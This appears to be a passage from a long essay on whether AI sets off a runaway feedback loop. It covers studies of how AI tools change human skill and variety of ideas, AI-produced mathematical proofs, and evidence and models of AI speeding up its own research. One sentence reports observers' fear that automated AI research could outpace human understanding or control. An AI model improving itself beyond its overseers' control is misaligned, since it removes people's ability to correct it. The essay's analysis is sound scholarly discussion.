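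This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess, a lead of 400 rating points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is unclear whether to count the rating or the odds. The useful measure for a feedback loop is how much faster the improved machine can produce the next improvement, which a chess rating doesn't capture.

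Thorstad is more convincing when he examines opposing arguments. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. A fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. It can't show that the gains stay proportionate through many rounds of improvement, as Chalmers's argument requires.

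### When effort rises faster than difficulty

*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* gives the strongest reply to this evidence. It accepts that ideas are getting harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. Thorstad himself notes that some models of explosive growth, including Roodman's, already allow for falling research productivity.

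This example uses the equation of Bloom and colleagues with d equal to 3, roughly their figure for the whole economy. Technology starts at 1, growing by 1 per cent a year, and each doubling of technology cuts research productivity to an eighth. The table gives the growth rate for three possible responses of research effort, with the amount of effort in brackets.

| Technology | Research productivity | Effort rises 4-fold per doubling | Effort rises 8-fold per doubling | Effort rises 16-fold per doubling |
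|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% (1) | 1% (1) | 1% (1) |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.5% (4) | 1% (8) | 2% (16) |
| 4 | 1/64 | 0.25% (16) | 1% (64) | 4% (256) |

Research productivity falls by the same amount in all three cases, yet growth fades in the first, stays constant in the second and accelerates in the third, where the formula reaches infinity in year 100. A fall in research productivity therefore determines how fast effort has to grow, but it cannot rule out a runaway by itself, however steep it is.

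In the accelerating case, research effort must grow by 4 per cent a year at first, 8 per cent after 50 years and 16 per cent after 75. American research effort grew by about 4.3 per cent a year from the 1930s, yet economic growth still declined slightly.

*Where I have landed* points out that growth has sped up over the long run, so people's ability to find ideas must usually have improved faster than ideas got harder to find. For most of history, though, much of that improvement came from population growth, which is now slowing. Countries can still train a larger share of their people as researchers, but that share can't rise forever. If 1 per cent of a constant population did research and their number grew by 4.3 per cent a year, everybody would be a researcher in a little over a century. Machines that did research themselves would not face this limit.

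## What AI tools do to human thinking and discovery

People still do much of the world's research, so AI affects the feedback loop partly by changing the people who use it. The model of tools and inventors depended heavily on how much better tools raise inventive ability, which nobody has measured for AI. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how well Go professionals choose their moves, how well pupils do on a test after losing access to a chatbot, and how much a group's ideas differ. In some of these studies, people became more skilled. In others, they lost a skill or never learned it, and in several, each person's work improved but became more like the rest of the group's.

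### Learning from a stronger player

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. By the end of 2017, professionals could study with programs stronger than any human. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 to compare professional play before and after this change. For each move, they used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate the player's chance of winning, and compared it with the chance if the player had made KataGo's choice instead.

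The quality of play had changed little in 66 years. After superhuman programs appeared, a typical move lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points less than before. Each player makes thirty of the first sixty moves, so if these gains add up, a player who had improved this much would gain about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not.

New moves changed even more. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game. Before 2016, these moves were about 0.6 points worse than others, as one might expect of experiments. Afterwards they improved by about 1.1 points, which nearly closed the gap, and players tried them earlier in the game. This matters more for the feedback loop than accuracy does, because experimenting better is closer to inventing.

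There are good reasons to think that Go players learned something general from the programs rather than just memorising their moves. Play improved even among the 60 per cent of moves where the player did not choose KataGo's move, and in replies to opponents who had strayed from the program's line. It also improved between moves 21 and 50, when 99 per cent of games have already reached a new sequence. Some moves that differed from KataGo's could still have been memorised, however, if the player had learned a program's second choice. The study's main weakness is that superhuman programs reached the whole profession at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. It also covers only the first sixty moves of each game.

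Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract lessons directly from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero represents a chess position as a long list of numbers, and the team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. They searched for simple directions that separated the plans AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it carried information missing from human games and they could teach it to another AI.

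They then showed four of the world's best grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts. In one position, most strong players would capture on the side of the board near the enemy king, while AlphaZero moves its queen back and regroups its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters first chose moves unaided, then studied AlphaZero's choices, then tried new positions. On the new positions, all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than they had at first.

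The study, published in a journal in 2025, had only four players and no comparison group, so practice could explain part of the gain. Agreeing with AlphaZero on selected positions also doesn't show that the players would win more games. Still, the study makes it plausible that people can learn something a machine discovered even when nobody has put it into words. But these players were among the best in the world, and in chess a stronger program can always check the answer.

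### Skills that fade or never form

Go professionals have to play tournaments without AI, so they have an unusually strong reason to learn from it, much stronger than a pupil doing homework has. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics problems with their books and notes, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a version set up as a tutor, and then took a test without any help.

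Ordinary GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the tutor raised them by 127 per cent. But *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that pupils who had used ordinary GPT-4 scored 17 per cent lower on the unaided test than pupils who had never had it. The tutor largely prevented this harm.

The tutor gave hints instead of answers, and its instructions included the correct solutions and the mistakes teachers expected pupils to make. Ordinary GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong. The two versions differed in both accuracy and teaching method, so we can't tell from the experiment which mattered more. The experiment also covered only a few sessions in one school, with a model from 2023. Even the tutor's results were a little disappointing, because pupils who used it did more than twice as well on practice problems as pupils with books but learned no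 more.

Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students at Harvard one lesson through an AI tutor and another in a class built around problem-solving and discussion. The students typically learned more than twice as much from the tutor, and in less time. But the study covered only two lessons and tested students right after each one, and the instructors had written detailed guidance for the tutor.

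Programmers are a more important case for the feedback loop because they build the next tools. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the AI users averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, although the AI users had hardly saved any time. AI users who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it write the code, but this comparison is weak because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the keener ones may have asked more questions.

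All three experiments were short. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people notice how much they rely on AI, describes a study of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that a chatbot could easily solve, and later did worse on supervised questions testing what they remembered. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a working paper from June 2026 that appears to describe the same data. Rismanchian, one of the researchers, worries that students may also be giving up the thinking that writing and science involve. The tutoring logs do not show who used ChatGPT, however, and schools changed in other ways over those ten years, including during the pandemic.

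Microsoft sells AI tools, yet its *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of classroom studies, concludes that students may fail to develop reasoning skills if AI lets them skip the struggle that learning requires.

The best-known evidence that AI tools can make people lose a skill, rather than fail to learn it, comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to point out possible growths. They compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

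It is unclear whether AI caused the fall of about a fifth within three months, which would be alarming if it did. The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, and the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The study does not give a reliable estimate of how fast skill fades, but it justifies a trial in which doctors use AI in randomly chosen months.

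People also need skill to notice when a tool is wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For beginners, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent. The experiment measured misplaced trust, not loss of skill, but it suggests that experience helps protect people from a tool's mistakes. If AI prevents beginners from gaining that experience, fewer people will be able to catch its errors later.

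*Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) is the most famous study in this area and one of the smallest. They asked 54 adults to write essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, in three twenty-minute sessions over four months, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain areas. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups.

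Only 18 people came back for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT users wrote unaided and the unaided writers used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed weaker connections between brain regions, and Kosmyna's group described the effect of using ChatGPT as "cognitive debt". But these people, about nine in all, were writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the people they were compared with had already done so three times.

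Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recommend a more conservative reading of the study's results because of its small sample and problems in the analysis and reporting of the recordings. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, add that the study measured brain activity during a task and cannot establish a permanent change. Engelbart's framework would also predict that a brain does less while a tool does the work, and the recordings cannot show whether person and tool together did better.

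*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, suggests a cycle in which they hand work to AI, become less able to do it alone, and so hand over more. It found that older students and those with more experience of AI did not automatically use it more responsibly. If this cycle exists, it is a positive feedback loop that lowers human ability, and it could run alongside the loop that improves the tools.

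Jolakoski and colleagues modeled how such a cycle might behave. Their equations track people's ability to reason about new problems and the knowledge they have built up. A third, fast-changing quantity, the capability of machines, alters how these two affect each other. In one version, AI reduces how much reasoning adds to knowledge. People's ability settles at a stable level as long as their dependence on AI stays below a threshold. Past the threshold, that stable level no longer exists, so a slight increase in dependence could lead to a very large fall in ability. In other versions, ability declines smoothly or rises and falls in cycles. The equations also allow AI to improve human thinking.

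Jolakoski and colleagues call irreversible decline a hypothesis, and nobody has followed AI users long enough to test it.

### Better work that is more alike

In Henrich's model, a group gains skill only if people's attempts to copy a skill vary enough. In a group of about 4,550, a small loss of variation reduces the group's progress nine times as much as an equal improvement in the typical attempt increases it. A tool that helped every member a little could therefore slow the group's progress if it also made them all try the same things.

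Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked nearly 300 people to write very short stories and let some of them see ideas from GPT-4. When writers could see up to five of these ideas, readers rated their stories about 8 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The less creative writers gained most. But stories by writers who had seen AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another. Those writers all used the same model for a few minutes, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect on people who use different models in different ways.

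Designers can get stuck on AI suggestions. *PAUSE* reports on an experiment in which novices who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures.

In the largest study of AI's effect on variety, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find papers that relied on AI methods among 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received almost five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects more than a year earlier. But the AI papers covered about a 5 per cent narrower range of topics, and later papers that cited them were 22 per cent less likely to cite one another. The team thinks AI draws scientists towards subjects that already have plenty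 of data.

The career figures are hard to interpret because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories probably adopted AI first and would have done well anyway. Most of the period came before chatbots, so "AI" here often means a specialised program for sorting images or predicting structures. A narrower range in equal-sized samples of papers doesn't show that science as a whole covers less, because scientists who write three times as many papers can cover slightly less ground per paper and still explore more in total. The narrowing may still matter if nobody works on the neglected subjects.

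People and AI can also exaggerate each other's mistakes. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot (2024) showed people groups of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were on average sadder or happier. People answered "sadder" 53 per cent of the time, though the correct share was half. An algorithm trained on their answers gave that answer 65 per cent of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers then became more biased towards answering "sadder", much more than participants who saw other people's answers.

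The bias is amplified because, when faces are hard to classify, an algorithm trained to match human answers can score well by leaning the way people lean, only more consistently. Glickman and Sharot, whose experiments involved 1,401 people in total, found the same kind of drift in other tasks, including judgements about who looked like a financial manager after people had seen AI-generated pictures. They also found that an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the danger of the feedback depends on how good the algorithm is. The tasks were brief and people had no strong opinions about them, so they might resist the algorithm's influence more on questions they know or care about.

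Tianyi Alex Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to a whole society with their lock-in hypothesis. Companies train language models on what people write, people take ideas from the models, and the next models are trained on what those people write. Suppose somebody guesses the length of a river and a model trained on that guess repeats it back. The person may take this as confirmation, though nobody has measured the river. Qiu's group argues that if people trust the models enough, and the models draw heavily enough on what people write, everyone can become confident of something false.

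"The Lock-in Hypothesis: Stagnation by Algorithm" tests whether the feedback loop between language models and their users reduces the variety of ideas and can lock in false beliefs. It uses simulations and WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. The variety of ideas in the conversations dropped after some new versions of GPT came out and stayed lower. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but new versions may also have attracted different users or tasks, and less varied conversations don't necessarily mean that people believe anything false. The simulations show that lock-in is possible, but not how much new evidence would break it. False beliefs about how to live might last much longer than those that a measurement can correct, such as a false belief about the length of a river.

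### Mathematics that people have not absorbed

In 2026 mathematicians began to face all of these questions at once. In May AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. In September OpenAI solved the problem of whether the Navier-Stokes equations for a flowing liquid can break down, and in October it released hundreds more results. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859.

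In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected to how companies use them as a benchmark. Solving problems, they wrote, is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When a person solved a famous problem, the solution nearly always contained a new idea, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. Supervisors also use problems to train students. The medallists fear that a flood of hurried solutions will leave nobody to do this work, and that ideas will stop passing from one generation to the next.

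More than 7,200 people had signed the Fields medallists' letter by 16 September. The Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, replied that many mathematicians, including him, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end. But he accepts that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by writing out cubes and the differences between them, then the differences between those differences. He failed, but understood this method much better when he met it again in lessons. A child who could ask an AI for the proof would have less reason to spend hours trying to find one, which is also the concern behind the school experiments.

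Tao (2026) had described the danger for research eight days before the declaration, in a Mastodon post about the Navier-Stokes problem. He explained that the answer has little direct use because engineers and weather forecasters already know from experience what their simulations of fluids can do. He saw the value in the methods that people would develop while working toward the answer. A solution produced mainly by AI might therefore "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. OpenAI announced its solution later the same month.

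The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most extreme case so far. Alpöge published it only as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent programs had checked it, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified that it proves the right statement. Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later admitted this was a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000, which would take more than three years to read at fifty pages a day.

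In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that the AI's code should not count as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because people must be able to share, follow and gain insight from a proof. One can define "proof" that way, but the hypothesis is true whatever one calls the code. A more useful question is what people can now do that they couldn't before.

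Mathematicians can use a proven result as a fact even if they don't fully understand its proof. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of statements beginning "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", all of which now hold without the "if". In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind adds that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully understood, so building on checked machine proofs gives them more to work with. He is right about the practice. People in the rolling-wheel experiment improved the wheel without understanding it, and most people who use a computer could not explain how it works.

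Knowing that this particular theorem is true, though, changes fairly little, because mathematicians already believed it and had worked out many of its consequences. They wanted a proof mainly because they expected it to need new mathematics or a link between previously unconnected areas. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the code is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains such ideas. If it does, people will have to extract those ideas before they can apply them to other problems.

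Some AI-assisted results are much easier to understand than others. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that a result about ideal fluids without friction came with a proof that people can read, a stronger Navier-Stokes result had a readable but incomplete one, and the Riemann hypothesis result had only code. AI contributed heavily to all three, so AI-assisted proofs can be readable. But Torres also describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the written argument for OpenAI's earlier Navier-Stokes result does not match the Lean proof released with it, so studying the text would not teach a reader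 how the checked proof works.

Mathematicians have begun to look for ways to help people understand new proofs faster. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give people who produce a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they used to give for a new proof. Tao's *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026) invited readers to use AI to explore a family of arguments about prime numbers, with the aim of improving human understanding instead of replacing it. Chess grandmasters have learned concepts from AlphaZero, which gives some reason for optimism, but someone first had to identify those concepts and find positions to illustrate them. Mathematicians also have no simple test, like a chess engine's evaluation, for whether a person has understood a proof. People also need time to learn,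 and they need just as much when machines produce theorems faster.

Until people learn from the Riemann proof, it adds a theorem to the stock of tools but does very little to make mathematicians more inventive. One such theorem does no harm, but if people didn't learn from most new results, human ability would stop rising with the tools, as in the model where people reach a ceiling. The human part of the loop would slow down even as theorems accumulated faster than ever, and any further acceleration would have to come from machines that build on one another's results.

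## When the tools do the research themselves

Until recently, a person had to learn a new tool, have an idea and build something with it before that tool could lead to a better one. AI companies now use their own models to write much of the code for the next models and to do some of the research. That part of the loop doesn't require people to learn anything first. Writers on AI call this process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

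In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe a disagreement among observers about how new this work is. Some think that fully automated AI research is coming, and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control. Others see only a mundane extension of existing software. Engelbart's programmers, after all, were already using their software to improve that same software in 1968.

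### Researchers that a company can copy

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to educate. Once a company has trained a model, it can start another copy almost at once, and the copy knows everything the first one knew. The number of copies depends on how many chips the company has and how efficiently its software uses them. Human population and learning time therefore no longer limit the feedback loop. Better technology stopped producing faster population growth in the 1960s, but it could produce faster growth in the number of model copies, because extra output can pay for more chips.

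Copies of one AI model may be a poor substitute for a crowd, though. In Henrich's model, a group advances because its members try different things, and a thousand copies with the same training may all try similar things. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) cites the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam's argument that swarms of AI agents are less effective than many people believe.

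The equation of Bloom and colleagues shows why copying matters so much. In it, technology grows at a percentage rate of c·S·A^(−d), where A is the level of technology, S is research effort and d measures how quickly research gets harder. With human researchers, S grows only as fast as people train and pay more of them. Suppose instead that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can then run twice as many researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. With suitable units, the equation becomes

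dA/dt = c·A^(2−d)

This leads to runaway growth if d is below 1. Bloom's estimates of d are 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the whole economy, but neither is for AI software.

Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated that figure. They use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research on it doubles. In the equation above, r is 1/d, so a runaway needs r above 1. Their best guess for r was 1.2, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how widely outcomes vary across that range if r stays constant and the first doubling takes a year.

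| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings in total | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 years | 8 years | about 18,000 years | never |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 years | 0.79 years | 6.3 years | after 9.2 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 years | 0.37 years | 2.5 years | after 2.5 years |

Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls as software approaches its limits, so they don't predict infinite progress. They thought there was about a 60 per cent chance that such a loop would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

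This is the best argument for a runaway because it depends on a measurable quantity reaching a specific threshold. But the estimate is based on years when companies were adding chips as well as researchers, so some of the progress attributed to more research may have come from bigger experiments. If so, r would be lower when the number of chips is fixed, and a small drop from 1.2 would put it below the threshold.

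### What programmers gain

The best-known experiment on AI and programmers found that AI slowed them down. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and allowed them to use AI on randomly chosen tasks. The developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a range of 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them about a fifth.

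In February 2026, METR (2026) reported results from a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new developers took 4 per cent less, though the uncertainty ranges for both estimates include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to take part, because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. METR had also cut the pay from 150 dollars an hour to 50, which probably drove more people away. The reluctance to work without AI suggests that the tools had become much more useful, but doesn't prove it, because the developers in the first experiment also liked a tool that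 was slowing them down.

Companies often just ask their staff instead. In July 2026, METR (2026) listed two such estimates of how much more productive AI makes researchers. The document that Anthropic released with its Mythos Preview model gave an estimate of about fourfold, and METR's own work gave about twofold, both with strong warnings. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

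### How fast the models are improving

Another approach is to ignore working hours and measure whether the models are getting better faster. METR's staff did this inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, with access to data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

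The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The choice of tests may also matter. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's.

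METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. If the pace has risen only to 1.4, the lower estimate, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) is not surprised by METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is in sight, and thinks the situation looks grim. But he points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis bears most directly on whether the loop can continue.

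A doubled pace also does not show that the loop is running away. In a runaway, each gain in ability would raise the pace again, whereas a single change in method could double the pace once and leave it there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), thinks this is what happened. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's pace rose by a similar amount in late 2025. If AI coding assistants had caused this second acceleration, OpenAI's pace should have doubled again, yet each company seems to have had only one doubling. On this account, Anthropic benefited from reasoning later than OpenAI did.

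Epoch AI's own analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), supports the first half of this. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. More recent scores are harder to explain that way. According to Epoch AI, the record on its index rose from 150 in August 2025 to about 158.6 in March 2026, or about 15 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, which makes the pace since March about 23 points a year. Eight months is a short period, but this is faster than the trend that reasoning models started.

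OpenAI's figures for pretraining show a much sharper change. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast amount of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent.

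The sevenfold speedup is large partly because the earlier figure was so small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years at the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3, for instance, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability.

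The sudden fall in loss could also have happened without any feedback loop. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with a large stock of unused computing power. Gw calls this the hypothesis to beat rather than a certainty, which seems right. If it is correct, loss would soon return to a slower decline, so another year of figures should help to decide between the explanations.

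The measures disagree even about whether 2026 was unusual. METR's researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use a long output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss is measured one token at a time, while a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem. Differences in how well models use those tokens could explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend while two capability indexes did not. Better models are also harder to test, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's November evaluation of public models.

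### The slow steps

Suppose that one improvement to an AI model takes 100 days. For 90 of them people think and write code, and for the other 10 they wait for a test to run. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times faster, those 90 days become 9, and the whole process takes 19 days instead of 100, which is 5.3 times faster. If AI does them a hundred times faster, the process takes 10.9 days. If AI does them instantly, it still takes 10 days, so the process can never run more than ten times faster. In general, making a share f of a process s times faster makes the whole process

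1/(1 − f + f/s)

times faster. This may be why researchers report larger gains than the models show. If AI made people four times as fast at two-thirds of their work, research would go only twice as fast.

The same ten days have a different effect in a loop. Suppose each round of research makes the model 10 per cent better. If a round takes 100 days, a year has room for 3.65 rounds, which improve the model by 42 per cent. If a round takes ten days, there is room for 36.5, which improve it about 32-fold. Because no round can take less than ten days, the growth rate stops rising once the thinking is instant, and the model never reaches infinity at a finite date. But a 32-fold improvement every year would be an explosion by any ordinary standard. An argument against an explosion therefore has to show that some step is slow enough to prevent one and will stay that slow.

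In AI research, the slow step is mostly computing. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three or four months. AI could produce a thousand promising ideas in that time, but a company would have enough chips to try only a few at full size. Better researchers could choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones, but nobody knows how much that would help. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to find out from records of four leading companies between 2014 and 2024, but the result depended on how they modeled the data. In one version, extra researchers could largely replace extra computing power, while in another, which allowed for the growing size of the best models, researchers were of little use without more computing power.

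A program that only redesigns models might also miss the main source of past gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can help select and write data, but some of it has to come from outside the computer. The experiment used very little computing power by current standards, so the proportions may differ in the largest models.

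Hardware is slower still. The programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), complains that people who expect a runaway have never had to ship a physical product. His company makes a device about as complicated as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, a chip warps in the oven, and the boat from China takes three weeks no matter how clever the buyer is. Making a chip takes three months. These delays limit how fast companies get more chips, but the loop in Davidson and Houlden's argument needs only better software on the chips they already have.

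The economists Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, and Christopher Tonetti extend the argument to the whole economy. They call the tasks that machines do badly "weak links", because output depends mostly on the worst-performing tasks, and improving the others adds less and less. Computers have become millions of times better at calculating without making economic growth much faster, as one would expect if people still had to do the other tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. Growth accelerates, but output in 2040 is only about 4 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. They assume that machines take over tasks at roughly the past pace. If AI learned to do the remaining tasks within a few years, the weak links would disappear much sooner.

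In much of science, testing limits the pace of research. Cells take days to grow, and a trial of a heart drug may have to follow patients for years. If AI gives a scientist forty hypotheses instead of four, but there is still time to test only four, the other thirty-six have to wait. The extra hypotheses still help, because the scientist can choose the most promising four to test, but each test takes as long as before.

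### The autumn 2026 debate

*Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, an essay Naam published on 27 September, started much of the argument that autumn. Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". If Naam means the same threshold as Yudkowsky, at which each improvement sets off one more of the same size, then each improvement now sets off another only a tenth to a fifth as large, and all the later rounds together add 11 to 25 per cent to the first gain.

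Smith lists Naam's main reasons. OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Each gain in AI's ability should speed up research by less than the one before. Faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing power. And progress showed no sign yet of accelerating.

The last reason is weaker now, because METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than six weeks later. The others still hold. Naam himself expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. He estimates that the loop is five times too weak today, but it could strengthen if models learn to handle longer pieces of research, so his figure is better evidence about 2026 than about 2030.

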